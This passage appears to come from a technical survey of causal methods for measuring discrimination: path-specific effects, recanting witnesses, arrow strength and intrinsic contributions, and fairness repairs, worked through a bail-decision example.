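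Orujlu and colleagues also tried this on two versions of a detailed simulation of the human retina. In one version, they blocked 40% of the connections from light-sensitive cells to the next layer and strengthened the others to compensate. When they fixed the voltage of a light-sensitive cell, the two versions' responses differed by only 0.044 on average on their measure of distance between distributions. When they set the connection strengths directly, the difference was 0.131, about three times as large. They ran only two simulated patches of retina and report no significance test for that difference, so the logical argument is stronger evidence than the simulation.

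The advantage depends on the experimenter being unable to intervene on the inner steps. If the experimenter could set the value that enters one multiplication, that value would be a node to intervene on. Likewise, in the court example, once the graph includes the case file as a variable between R and J, changing the file is an ordinary node intervention.

### The recanting witness

Questions about discrimination often concern edges further down the graph. If group membership influences where people live, an agency might ask how much of a gap arises because judges hold people's addresses against them. The answer is a path-specific effect, the effect a change in R has when it passes along chosen paths only.

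*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the conditions under which path-specific effects can be computed from data. Its example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and in the graph everything except the headaches affects survival directly. The harm from combining AZT with antibiotics is the difference between the drug's total effect and its effect if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This difference cannot be computed even with data from every possible experiment on the variables in the graph, but the corresponding difference for painkillers can be.

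The difference is due to pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. Pneumonia must take the value it has with AZT on the direct path and the value it has without AZT on the path through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, since its "story" changes from one path to the other. A variable W other than the source is a recanting witness if the change reaches W along an open path, continues from W to the outcome along an open path, and is blocked on another path from W to the outcome. Headaches are not a recanting witness because they affect survival only through painkillers, so blocking the edge from painkillers to survival is the same as blocking the edge from AZT to headaches.

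A small example proves that a recanting witness makes the effect impossible to compute from data. The graph has the edges R→L, L→E, L→J and E→J. L is the district where a defendant lives, 0 or 1, and half of each group lives in each district. Employment, E, matches L 90% of the time, so 90% of people in district 1 have a job and 90% of people in district 0 do not. Judges refuse bail (J = 1) when L and E differ. This rule is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

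Consider two possible worlds behind these records:

- In the constant world, group membership never changes where anyone lives, so L(1) = L(0) for everybody.
- In the flipping world, everybody would live in the other district if they belonged to the other group, so L(1) = 1 − L(0).

In both worlds, L is equally likely to take either of its two values in each group, E copies L with 10% error, and the judges refuse 10% of defendants. Every experiment that sets R, L or E also has the same result in both worlds.

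When the change from R=0 to R=1 passes along L→J only for 1,000 members of group 0, their employment still follows L(0), but the judges respond to L(1). In the constant world, the judges still refuse 100 people. In the flipping world, the judges respond to the opposite district for all 1,000, so the 900 people whose employment used to match their district no longer match, and the judges refuse them. The same data are therefore compatible with effects of both 0 and 0.8. If a fraction f of people would change district, the refusal rate would be 0.1 + 0.8f, so every effect between 0 and 0.8 is possible.

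The records give the distributions of L(0) and L(1) separately but not their joint distribution, which determines how many people would live elsewhere if their group were different. The counterexample of Avin and colleagues works the same way, with a hidden cause that takes three values. The outcome has probability 1 in one of their models and 5/6 in the other.

The effect of L itself does not have this problem. If we set L to 1 for the judges and to 0 for employment, the refusal rate is 0.9 in both worlds. We don't know whether a change of group would change anyone's L.

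Avin and colleagues proved that a path-specific effect with a recanting witness can never be identified from data, and that any path-specific effect without one can be identified if the model is Markovian. They also showed that every identified path-specific effect equals one that blocks only edges leaving the source. If the model is Markovian and all variables are observed, the agency can therefore compute the effects of R through R→E, R→J, or any combination of edges leaving R. It may not be able to compute the part of R's influence that passes through an edge such as L→J.

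Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen fit this result into their hierarchy by adding path interventions, which give R a separate value for each path. Under the multiple-worlds model, a path intervention is identifiable from data exactly when it gives R the same value for all paths that begin with the same edge, which makes it an edge intervention.

| Intervention | Example | Single-world model | Multiple-worlds model |
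|---|---|---|---|
| Node | R is 1 on every edge | identified | identified |
| Edge | R is 1 on R→J and 0 on R→E | not identified | identified |
| Path | R is 1 along R→L→J and 0 along R→L→E→J | not identified | not identified |

The agency can still forecast some policies on the lower edge. Suppose it removes addresses from the files and judges then assume that everyone lives in district 1. This sets L to 1 on L→J for everybody, so the edge g-formula applies. Judges would refuse the half of defendants who have no job, in both the constant world and the flipping world. To make this forecast, the agency needs to know what judges would assume in place of the address, but not where anyone would have lived in another group.

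Further assumptions can also make the path effect computable from data. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that in a linear model with independent, normally distributed errors, the data identify every path intervention. In such a model R shifts L by the same amount for everyone, and since the average shift in the example is zero, nobody would move. It is also enough to assume that R never shifts L in opposite directions for different people. If membership of group 1 never moves anyone from district 1 to district 0, and both groups have the same share in each district, nobody moves. Both assumptions select the constant world, and the records can't confirm either.

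Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, point out a third case. If the outcome is linear in the witness and the later mediator, with no interaction between them, the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1) drops out of the calculation. This condition fails in the example because the effect of a job on the judges' decision reverses from one district to the other. Interaction therefore prevents the data from determining one share of the gap, as well as preventing the shares from adding up.

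### Hidden common causes

So far the data have included every variable that influences two others. When a common cause is unrecorded, even the effects along R→J and R→E may be impossible to compute from the data.

Suppose half of the defendants in each group are ill, and the records do not mention illness. Everyone in group 1 is unemployed, but in group 0 only the ill are. The judges refuse bail to the ill and ignore group and employment. They refuse half of each group, so there is no gap in refusal rates. But among the unemployed, they refuse everyone in group 0 and only half of group 1. Anyone who compares defendants with the same employment would conclude that judges strongly favour group 1, although group plays no part in their decisions.

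*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) illustrates this bias, known as "explaining away", with a hallway light that has a switch at each end. A person who sees the light come on without touching her switch knows that someone else flipped the other one. Likewise, among the unemployed, being in group 1 explains the lack of a job and so makes illness less likely. The group coefficient in a regression would then reflect illness as well as the judges' behaviour.

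Some effects can still be computed when two variables share a hidden cause. In Shpitser's example, a drug prevention programme affects an early outcome, attendance at health screenings and later health, and an unrecorded trait, such as conscientiousness, influences both the early outcome and later health. The data identify the effect that runs from the programme through screening to health, because the early outcome and later health both receive the same value of the programme. They do not identify the effect along the direct edge from programme to health, which would require different values for the two. In the bail graph, if employment and refusal share a hidden cause, the data do not identify the effects along R→E and R→J for the same reason.

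The total effect can also be computed from data when R and J share a hidden cause, if R affects J only through a recorded mediator that the hidden cause does not affect. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that the formula for this case, the front-door formula, is a special case of the edge g-formula for another graph. Hidden causes and recanting witnesses can occur together, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) notes that conventional mediation analysis typically requires that neither be present.

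### Repairs and what each one gives up

Interventional effects, also called randomised mediator effects, replace each defendant's own employment status with a random draw from the distribution for group 0 or group 1, within levels of any characteristics that precede group membership. The indirect effect is the change in refusals when the draws switch from one group's distribution to the other's. The direct effect is the change in refusals when R switches and the draws still come from the same distribution. Neither effect depends on what would happen to the same person under both values of R, so both can be identified from data despite a recanting witness, if there are no hidden common causes.

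In the district example, the draws also make employment unrelated to where a person lives, which raises the refusal rate from 10% to 50% even with R unchanged. Díaz and colleagues note that the direct and indirect effects therefore add up to the effect of a different intervention, which generally differs from the total effect.

In 2022 the biostatistician Caleb Miles identified a more serious flaw. An interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even if the mediator transmits nothing for any individual. Suppose a court covers two districts, each with half of each group. In district A, half of the people in each group have a job, and judges refuse to release the unemployed. In district B, everyone in group 0 has a job and no one in group 1 does, but judges release everybody. Group never affects a decision through employment, because it does not change employment in A and employment does not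 matter in B. Overall, 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1 are unemployed. If the graph lets group influence district, the method draws employment from these overall rates, ignoring district. Refusals in A then rise from 25% under group 0's rate to 75% under group 1's, while refusals in B stay at zero. The method therefore reports an average indirect effect of 25 points, although the court refuses both groups at the same rate.

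Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, intervenes on the information that travels along an edge and leaves the person's own group alone, as an audit study does. One of his operations feeds the edge noise, in the form of a group label drawn at random. In the interacting version, judges who saw random labels would refuse 26% of group 0 and 38% of group 1. The gap would fall from 0.28 to 0.12, so R→J carries 0.16 and R→E carries 0.12. (These values lie halfway between those from the two switching orders, because the groups are the same size.)

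Another of his operations handles the recanting witness by keeping the person's own L on one path and using a fresh random draw from the distribution of L on the other. Later work calls this draw the recanting twin, and *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends it to policies that modify each person's exposure. To measure the effect along R→L→J, one changes the defendant's own district from L(0) to L(1) for the judges, while employment depends on the district of another person chosen at random. The effect is identifiable from the data because no step requires knowing both L(0) and L(1) for the same person.

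Díaz proves that each twin effect is zero if its path transmits nothing for anyone, a property that interventional effects lack. Each twin effect also has the right sign if its path works in the same direction for everyone. However, twin effects cannot be interpreted as the result of an action someone could take. The effects of the four paths in his graph also need a fifth term to add up to the total effect. This term belongs to neither of the two paths through the recanting witness, and is zero if that variable is not actually a recanting witness.

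The guarantee holds in only one direction. In the district example, both twin effects and the leftover are zero whichever world is true, because strangers' districts match a defendant's half the time before and after the change. In the flipping world, however, passing the change along L→J raises the refusal rate by 0.8, and then also passing it along L→E lowers it by 0.8, so the twin effects are zero even though there are two large effects that cancel.

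Le and colleagues measured how often twin effects mislead in less extreme cases. They simulated 320 combinations of parameters in several scenarios and compared the twin effects with the natural path-specific effects, which they could compute because they had built the models. Depending on the scenario, the two methods ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56% of the combinations, which would matter to an agency that can afford only one remedy. They disagreed about the sign of an effect in 5% to 43%. Le and colleagues chose the parameters without a real application in mind, so these percentages are not error rates to expect in practice, and some of the sign disagreements were between values that differed by less than 0.05.

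Disagreements became more common as the correlation between the witness's two hypothetical values became more negative. That correlation is 1 in the constant world and −1 in the flipping world, and it cannot be computed from any data. The size of the leftover term did not predict the disagreements. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues derive a limit, computable from data, on how far a twin effect can be from the natural one. For L→J in the district example, the limit is 0.9 and the difference in the flipping world is 0.8, so an analyst who computed the limit would know not to rely on the zero.

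## 2013 to 2020: measuring an edge's strength by cutting it

The effects described so far measure the difference in refusals between two chosen values of a cause, such as R=0 and R=1. In 2013 Dominik Janzing, David Balduzzi, Moritz Grosse-Wentrup and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed a measure of the strength of the arrow itself. Any graph leaves out some weak influences, and they wanted an objective way to tell weak arrows from strong ones. They picture an arrow as a wire that carries the value of the cause to the effect. They cut the wire, feed random values into the end attached to the effect, and calculate how much the probabilities of the whole system change.

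### Five postulates

Before defining the measure, they list properties it should have. Two of these properties use mutual information, I(X;Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is 0 if X and Y are independent and 1 if Y copies a fair coin X. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), is the average reduction among cases with the same value of Z. C_S is the strength of a set S of arrows, and C_{X→Y} is the strength of the single arrow X→Y.

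- P0, causal Markov condition: if C_S = 0, the joint distribution satisfies every independence implied by the graph without the arrows in S.
- P1, mutual information: if the whole graph is X→Y, then C_{X→Y} = I(X;Y).
- P2, locality: C_{X→Y} depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- P3, quantitative Markov condition: C_{X→Y} ≥ I(X;Y | the other direct causes of Y).
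- P4, heredity: if S is part of T and C_T = 0, then C_S = 0.

They present these as natural requirements and do not claim that every reasonable measure must meet them.

P0 rules out the average effect as a measure of an edge's strength. In the first section's example, Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins X and Z (1 when exactly one of them is 1), and the average effect of X on Y is zero. But the arrow X→Y can't be deleted, because for any fixed Z, changing X always changes Y, and no graph without the arrow can reproduce that.

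P1 is more debatable. Janzing and colleagues considered using channel capacity instead, which is the most information X could transmit to Y if someone could freely choose how often X takes each value. They preferred mutual information because it reflects the values that actually occur, and because data provide little information about rare ones. An arrow's strength therefore depends on how common each value of the cause is.

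### The cut

Cutting R→J leaves group and employment as they are, but judges now respond to a group label r′ drawn at random from the population:

P_{R→J}(r, e, j) = P(r) · P(e | r) · Σ_{r′} P(j | r′, e) · P(r′)

The strength is the relative entropy between the original distribution P and the post-cutting distribution P_S:

C_S = D(P ‖ P_S) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum is over all combinations x of the variables' values. Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. When several arrows are cut, each loose end receives its own independent draw.

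In the interacting version, random labels change only the treatment of the unemployed. Judges refuse 30% of them in group 0 and 70% in group 1, and with random labels they would refuse 50% in both groups. The relative entropy between 30% and 50% is 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.5) = 0.119 bits, and it is the same between 70% and 50%. The unemployed make up 40% of defendants, so the strength of R→J is 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.047 bits. At this strength, a typical set of 100 court records would be about 27 times as likely under the real court as under the one with the edge cut.

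### Cutting an edge and ignoring it

Deleting an arrow from the model and refitting the tables gives a different answer from cutting the arrow. Janzing and colleagues explain why with the example of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who request it more often because they are more afraid of infection. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of doses to people at random, regardless of their age or whether they want the vaccine. Deleting the arrow and refitting means predicting infection from age alone, using records in which the elderly received more doses.

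Of every 1,000 defendants in the court example, 100 are unemployed members of group 0 and 300 are unemployed members of group 1. Judges refuse 30 and 210 of them, respectively, or 240 in total. Ignoring R→J gives a predicted refusal rate of 60% for the unemployed, whereas cutting the arrow gives 50%. The loss from ignoring the arrow is the conditional mutual information, 0.0359 bits. The arrow's strength is 0.0475 bits, which is that loss plus the relative entropy between the two predictions, averaging 0.0116 bits over all defendants.

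Ignoring an arrow underestimates its influence most when the causes are closely linked. In the harsher court of the first section, employment reveals the group exactly, so ignoring R→J gives 0 bits, while cutting it gives 0.5 bits. The second number depends on table entries that can't be estimated from the court's records.

*Interaction Information for Causal Inference* (Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2017) applies the measure to graphs with the same shape as the bail graph. In these graphs, the strength of the arrow between the two causes equals their mutual information, and the strength of each arrow into the outcome is at least the corresponding conditional mutual information. In the interacting version, these lower bounds are 0.036 for R→J and 0.094 for E→J.

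### The bail graph in bits

The table compares the strength of each of the three arrows with how much the gap between the groups' refusal rates falls when only that arrow is cut.

| Arrow | Strength, additive version | Fall in gap, additive version | Strength, interacting version | Fall in gap, interacting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R→E | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| E→J | 0.068 | 0.12 | 0.110 | 0.12 |
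| R→J | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.16 |

In the interacting version, the direct edge R→J has the lowest strength, although cutting it would reduce the gap most, so an agency that chose its remedy by strength would choose the wrong one. In the additive version, R→E is 14 times as strong as R→J, but the two contribute almost equally to the gap. The strengths differ this much because group membership changes the probability of employment by 40 points and the judges' decision by 10, and for small differences, strength in bits grows roughly with the square of the difference.

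Locality also means that the strength of R→E does not depend on anything after employment. If judges stopped considering employment, R→E would contribute nothing to the gap, but its strength would still be 0.125. The same property makes lower edges easy to measure. In the district example of the previous section, L→J has a strength of 1 bit whether a change of group would move everybody or nobody, because the calculation does not depend on how people came to live where they do. But the effect of group through L→J could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

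Two further changes to the interacting version show that strength is a poor measure of discrimination. If judges swapped their treatment of the groups, refusing 70% of the unemployed in group 0 and 30% in group 1, R→J would keep its strength of 0.047 bits, but judges would now refuse more of group 0 overall (30%) than of group 1 (26%). If instead group 1 made up only 1% of defendants and judges treated everyone as before, the total effect would stay at 0.28 but the strength of R→J would fall to 0.003 bits, so an edge's strength can be close to zero even when a small minority suffers severe discrimination along it.

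The measure is useful for finding out how badly a model would misdescribe the whole system if one influence in it were replaced by noise. But relative entropy doesn't show which group is worse off or by how much, which is what discrimination concerns.

### Why strengths are not shares

Strengths add up when the arrows point at different variables, so the strength of all three arrows in the bail graph is the strength of R→E plus the joint strength of the two arrows into J. The strengths of arrows into the same variable need not add up. In the interacting version, R→J and E→J have a joint strength of 0.162 bits, slightly more than the 0.157-bit sum of their separate strengths.

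Janzing and colleagues use an error-correcting code to show that the discrepancy can be total. A sender transmits 2k + 1 copies of a fair bit, and the receiver adopts the majority value. With three copies (k = 1), the strengths are as follows.

- Cut one arrow into the receiver, and the two intact copies still form a majority. The receiver is always right, so the strength is 0.
- Cut two, and the receiver errs only if both random inputs are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The strength is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.
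- Cut all three, and the receiver's value is unrelated to the sender's. The strength is 1 bit.

Each arrow has zero strength, but together they carry all the information that reaches the receiver. A court that followed the majority of three reports, each recording only the defendant's group, would have the same structure. An auditor who tested the reports one at a time would find that none of them influenced the decision.

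The strengths of individual edges can also sum to more than the entropy of the variable they point to. When Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coin flips, each edge has a strength of 1 bit, so the total is 2 bits, although Y has only 1 bit of entropy.

If the causes depend on each other, cutting more arrows can give a lower strength. Let Z be 0 with probability 0.1, let X copy Z, and let Y be the exclusive-or of X and Z, which is then always 0. Cutting X→Y has a strength of 0.469 bits, but cutting both arrows into Y has a strength of only 0.286 bits. The published example names a different pair of arrows, but its formulas fit these. The example also shows why each cut arrow needs its own random draw. If both arrows received the same value, Y would stay at 0 and the measured strength would be zero.

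### Effects of a particular value

Schamberg, Chapman, Xie and Coleman criticised this family of measures in *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2020), using the example of a lottery. Winning greatly changes a person's spending, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is almost zero. A measure in bits describes the effect of the lottery as an institution, whereas a policymaker usually wants to know the effect of winning.

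Schamberg and colleagues also object that arrow strength can't separate direct from indirect effects. A birth control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pill has no total effect. The obvious counterpart of a total effect is the strength of all the arrows together, but under P4 this is positive whenever any one of them has positive strength. Schamberg and colleagues acknowledge that Janzing and colleagues had a different purpose, but find that arrow strength does not answer a clear causal question.

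Their alternative keeps relative entropy but compares one value of the cause at a time with letting the cause vary naturally. In the interacting version, judges refuse 50% of defendants if everyone belongs to group 1 and 36% if group membership follows its usual distribution. The relative entropy between these rates, 0.059 bits, is the specific total effect of belonging to group 1. The direct and indirect effects compare the same 50% with different rates. For the direct effect, defendants keep group 1's employment but judges respond to a randomly drawn group, which gives a refusal rate of 38% and an effect of 0.043 bits. For the indirect effect, judges treat everyone as group 1 but employment follows its overall distribution, which gives 40% and 0.029 bits.

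Now the direct effect exceeds the indirect one, in line with the gap. The two still don't sum to the total, since 0.043 + 0.029 is more than 0.059. For group 0, the direct and indirect effects are 0.006 and 0.002 bits, which sum to much less than the total of 0.066. Schamberg and colleagues accept this mismatch so that every effect has a non-negative size. Because the effects have no sign, the agency would still have to look at the refusal rates to see which group the judges disadvantage.

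Arrow strength is an average of such specific effects. If the graph contains only the cause, the mediator and the outcome, one computes the effect of each value of the cause with the mediator held fixed, then averages over the combinations of cause and mediator that occur. In the interacting version, this average hides that R→J has no influence on employed defendants.

Estimating the specific effects takes a lot of data when some combinations are rare. Schamberg and colleagues used these effects to study the climate and found that the two phases of the El Niño cycle affect land temperatures in the Pacific Northwest asymmetrically.

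### Intrinsic contribution

Janzing himself later argued that arrow strengths should not be read as contributions. With several independent causes, the strength of each arrow is the information its cause adds once all the others are known. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2021, first circulated in 2020), Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues point out that the sum of these strengths has no clear meaning and that the 2013 measure was never intended to measure contributions.

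A proposed alternative, the intrinsic contribution, does sum to a total, but it belongs to variables instead of arrows. Suppose that a delay to train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. The intrinsic contribution of B is the delay that B adds to what it inherited from A. Because of locality, the strength of the arrow from B to C is the same whether B generates its delay or passes it on.

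To calculate intrinsic contributions, one writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything else that influences it. Substituting these functions into one another expresses the outcome in terms of noise alone. A variable's contribution is how much the outcome's uncertainty, measured by variance or entropy, falls when that variable's noise becomes known. This amount depends on which other noise terms are already known, so the order matters, as it did for the gap. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues therefore average over all orders, using the Shapley value from game theory, and the resulting contributions sum to the outcome's total uncertainty.

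The bail example needs one extra assumption, because the tables do not show which individuals would keep their jobs in another group. Suppose that each defendant has a random score between 0 and 1 and is employed if the score falls below the probability in the table, and that each case has a similar score for the judge's decision. In the interacting version, the variance of J is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304. Group membership contributes 0.042 of it (18%), the other causes of employment 0.040 (17%), and the other causes of the judges' decisions 0.148 (64%).

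These are shares of the variation between defendants, which includes variation within each group. The 18% also combines R→J and R→E, because the noise of R passes through both arrows. An agency therefore cannot use it to choose between acting on judges and acting on jobs.

Different functions with the same graph and the same data can also give different contributions. If Y is the exclusive-or of X and a fair coin, X and Y look independent, but X contributes half a bit. If Y is just a fair coin, the data look identical and X contributes nothing. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues defend this by comparing it to encryption, arguing that a text contributes to its encrypted version even if nobody without the key can detect a connection. That is reasonable for a cipher, because somebody knows its mechanism, but in court the shares would rest partly on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from any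 record.

### The measure in software

DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference, implements both measures in its extension for graphical causal models. *DoWhy-GCM* (Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues, 2022) describes the extension, which Janzing helped develop. The library's guide, PyWhy's *Quantify Causal Influence*, lists arrow strength, intrinsic contribution and mediation analysis as separate methods, and presents only mediation analysis as a way to split a total effect into direct and indirect parts.

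According to PyWhy's *Direct Effect*, the function `arrow_strength` simulates a cut by shuffling the observed values of the cause. It returns relative entropy in bits if the outcome is categorical and a difference in variance if the outcome is continuous, though users can substitute their own measure. Using the change in the mean would not recover the gap. In the interacting version, cutting either arrow into J lowers the overall refusal rate from 36% to 32%.

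The variance setting also needs care, because the guide's explanation does not fit its results. The guide simulates X = 2Z + noise and Y = 3X + 4Z + noise, where Z and both noise terms have variance 1, and reports strengths of 41.3 for X→Y and 14.7 for Z→Y. It explains these roughly as the amounts by which the variance of Y rises when each arrow is removed. But cutting either arrow in this model lowers the overall variance of Y from 110 to 62, because X and Z no longer reinforce each other. The reported numbers match the increase in the variance that remains once the other cause is known, which is 45 for X→Y and 16 for Z→Y before sampling error.

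Version 0.14 of the library, the latest listed on pepy.tech's *dowhy* page, came out in November 2025. According to its release notes, mirrored on SourceForge (2025), it improves the calibration of the classifiers that the extension selects automatically. For a yes-or-no outcome such as bail, the strength in bits depends directly on the probabilities those classifiers estimate.

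## 2017 to 2020: fairness research labels paths and edges as fair or unfair

Arrow strength can't show which group an influence harms or whether the influence is legitimate. Computer scientists who searched records for discrimination usually relied on measures such as the difference or ratio between two groups' success rates. These showed which group was worse off but counted the whole gap as discrimination. From 2016 on, several research groups used path-specific effects to divide the gap among causal paths, which required them to decide which paths were unfair.

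### Direct and indirect discrimination as path effects

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, started from two legal categories. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably explicitly because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is relying, without good reason, on an apparently neutral attribute in a way that harms a protected group. An example is redlining, in which a lender refuses loans to certain zip codes where most residents belong to one racial group.

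In their example, race affects a loan decision directly, through zip code and through income. Race→Loan carries direct discrimination and Race→ZipCode→Loan carries indirect discrimination. They call Race→Income→Loan explainable, because a lender may reasonably turn down a low-income applicant. Nothing in the graph distinguishes zip code from income, so the user lists beforehand the "redlining attributes" that no decision-maker could justify using.

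The direct effect is then the effect along the single edge from the attribute to the decision, and the indirect effect is the effect along all paths that pass through a redlining attribute. For a set of paths π, a disadvantaged group c⁻ and an advantaged group c⁺,

SE_π(c⁺, c⁻) = P(favourable decision | c⁺ along π, c⁻ elsewhere) − P(favourable decision | c⁻ everywhere)

The calculation starts from the disadvantaged group, so in the interacting version of the bail example, the effects are the reductions in group 1's refusal rate calculated earlier. The direct effect is 0.24, and the indirect effect is 0.20 if the user lists employment as a redlining attribute. Zhang and colleagues note that the two effects need not add up to their joint effect. A follow-up, *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (2018), derives a counterpart of Pearl's identity for the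 total effect.

They define discrimination as an effect that exceeds a threshold τ. They set τ to 0.05, a value they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. They also test the change from c⁺ to c⁻, so that nobody has to decide in advance which group needs protection. Testing both directions changes the result here, because a test that started only from group 0 would find no indirect discrimination. Giving group 0 the employment of group 1 would raise its refusal rate by only 0.04, which is below the threshold.

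### Removing discrimination by rewriting the decision table

If an effect exceeds the threshold, their algorithm replaces the conditional probability table of the decision and leaves every other table alone. Of all the tables that keep both effects at or below τ in both directions, it picks the one that minimises

Σ_v [P′(v) − P(v)]²

where v runs over all combinations of values, P is the original joint distribution and P′ the new one. This is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly. The algorithm then generates a new dataset from the new table, and others can train predictive models on it.

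Suppose the agency accepts employment as a legitimate reason, so it runs the procedure on the interacting version with τ = 0.05 to remove only direct discrimination. The solution is as follows.

| Group | Employment | Defendants per 1,000 | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R=0 | employed | 400 | 20.0% | 21.1% |
| R=0 | unemployed | 100 | 30.0% | 55.3% |
| R=1 | employed | 200 | 20.0% | 15.8% |
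| R=1 | unemployed | 300 | 70.0% | 67.2% |

The direct effect falls from 0.24 to 0.05, but mainly because the new table has many more bail refusals among unemployed members of group 0. They are the smallest of the four categories, so changing their refusal rate adds the least to the squared differences from the original data. Unemployed members of group 1, whose treatment was the problem, hardly benefit, and total refusals rise from 360 to 373. The procedure keeps the data as close as possible to the original, which is a sensible aim for a data publisher but may not be what the agency wanted.

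When a recanting witness makes it impossible to determine the indirect effect from the data, the algorithm first deletes edges into the decision until that is possible. The earlier district example has edges R→L, L→E, L→J and E→J. If the user lists employment but not district as a redlining attribute, district is a recanting witness, and the algorithm removes E→J, as though judges had never looked at employment.

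### The census results of 2016 and 2017

They tested the method on the Adult dataset, an extract of United States census records that many fairness papers use. Sex was the protected attribute, marital status was the redlining attribute, and the decision was whether income exceeded $50,000. An earlier version, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), also uses 60,421 records from the 2001 Dutch census, with occupation as the decision. Software learned both graphs from the data using independence tests.

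| Data | Direct effect before | Direct effect after | Indirect effect before | Indirect effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.049 |
| Dutch census | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

By this criterion, the Adult data contained indirect but not direct discrimination against women, and the Dutch data contained direct but not indirect discrimination. (The two versions give different sizes for the Adult data, 65,123 and 48,842 records, but identical effects.) The repair reduced the offending effects only to the threshold, so "no discrimination" here means an effect of at most five percentage points.

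The 2016 version also shows that repairing the training data isn't enough. An older method, which weakens the link between sex and all other attributes, reduced the indirect effect in the training data to 0.050, but classifiers trained on those data produced predictions with an indirect effect of about 0.167. With the new method, four types of classifier produced indirect effects between 0.041 and 0.050, and their accuracy fell from about 81.8% to between 80.5% and 81.3%.

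These figures are now mainly of historical interest. No one decides whether a person earns more than $50,000 the way a judge decides on bail. The 0.175 means that the share of women with high incomes would be 17.5 percentage points higher if their marital status, and what follows from it, had the same distribution as men's. This counts as discrimination only because the user listed marital status as unjustifiable. The size of the figure also depends on the graph, which software learned after most attributes had been reduced to two values.

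### Fair models and corrected cases

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, agreed that discrimination is a path-specific effect but made three objections to this work. First, it uses tables of probabilities, which become unmanageable with many variables, so they wanted statistical models instead. Second, deleting edges to make an effect computable amounts to "redefining success", since the real court still has those edges. Third, new cases come from the unfair world, so a model that is fair in the repaired data may not be fair to them. The third objection is weaker against a repair that changes only the decision table, because the other variables keep the distribution from which new cases come.

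Their alternative fits a statistical model by maximum likelihood while keeping the unfair effect within chosen bounds. The fitted model describes a hypothetical "fair world" close to the real one. The constraint may alter the models of some variables. To predict for a new person, they ignore that person's values for those variables and average over the values such people would have in the fair world.

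In "Fair Inference on Outcomes" (2018), Nabi and Shpitser predicted which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. They treated the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct edge from race to reoffending as unfair. In the unconstrained model, changing race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 through the direct edge. Restricting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas leaving race out of the model lowered it to 64.0%.

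They also approximated COMPAS, the commercial software that scored these defendants, and estimated a direct factor of 2.1, which they called severely discriminatory. But COMPAS doesn't use race, so unless their approximation is inaccurate, this direct effect must pass through inputs missing from their records, such as family history.

Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, objected to averaging because it discards information about the individual. Suppose that belonging to group 1 reduces a person's work by four months a year, that the agency considers this edge unfair, and that a particular defendant in group 1 worked five months. Averaging would ignore the five months. Chiappa's method corrects them to nine, keeps whatever made this defendant work more or less than others, and then decides as if the defendant belonged to group 0. Later edges on the path need no separate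 correction, because they carry unfairness only as a consequence of the first. The correction is simple in a linear model, and for other models Chiappa estimates the individual part with neural networks. Both approaches depend on how much this person would have worked in group 0, which cannot be confirmed from records.

### Labels on variables and on edges

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) labels variables rather than paths, because judging every path separately is tedious. Janzing and Schölkopf, who had helped devise arrow strength, were co-authors. A resolving variable is one that the sensitive attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy is a variable, such as a name, that reveals the attribute and should not affect the decision. A sceptic objects to any path from the attribute to the decision that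 no resolving variable blocks, while a benevolent observer objects only to paths that run through a proxy. If employment is resolving, the sceptic objects only to R→J in the bail graph.

They proved that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates in the sceptic's sense. The proof uses two models that have different graphs but produce identical data, and the best predictor discriminates in only one of them. They also showed that hiding a proxy from a predictor may not remove the proxy's influence. If a name P affects another feature X with coefficient β, a prediction based on X alone is still influenced by the name. Basing the prediction on X − βP removes that influence, but this requires knowing the name.

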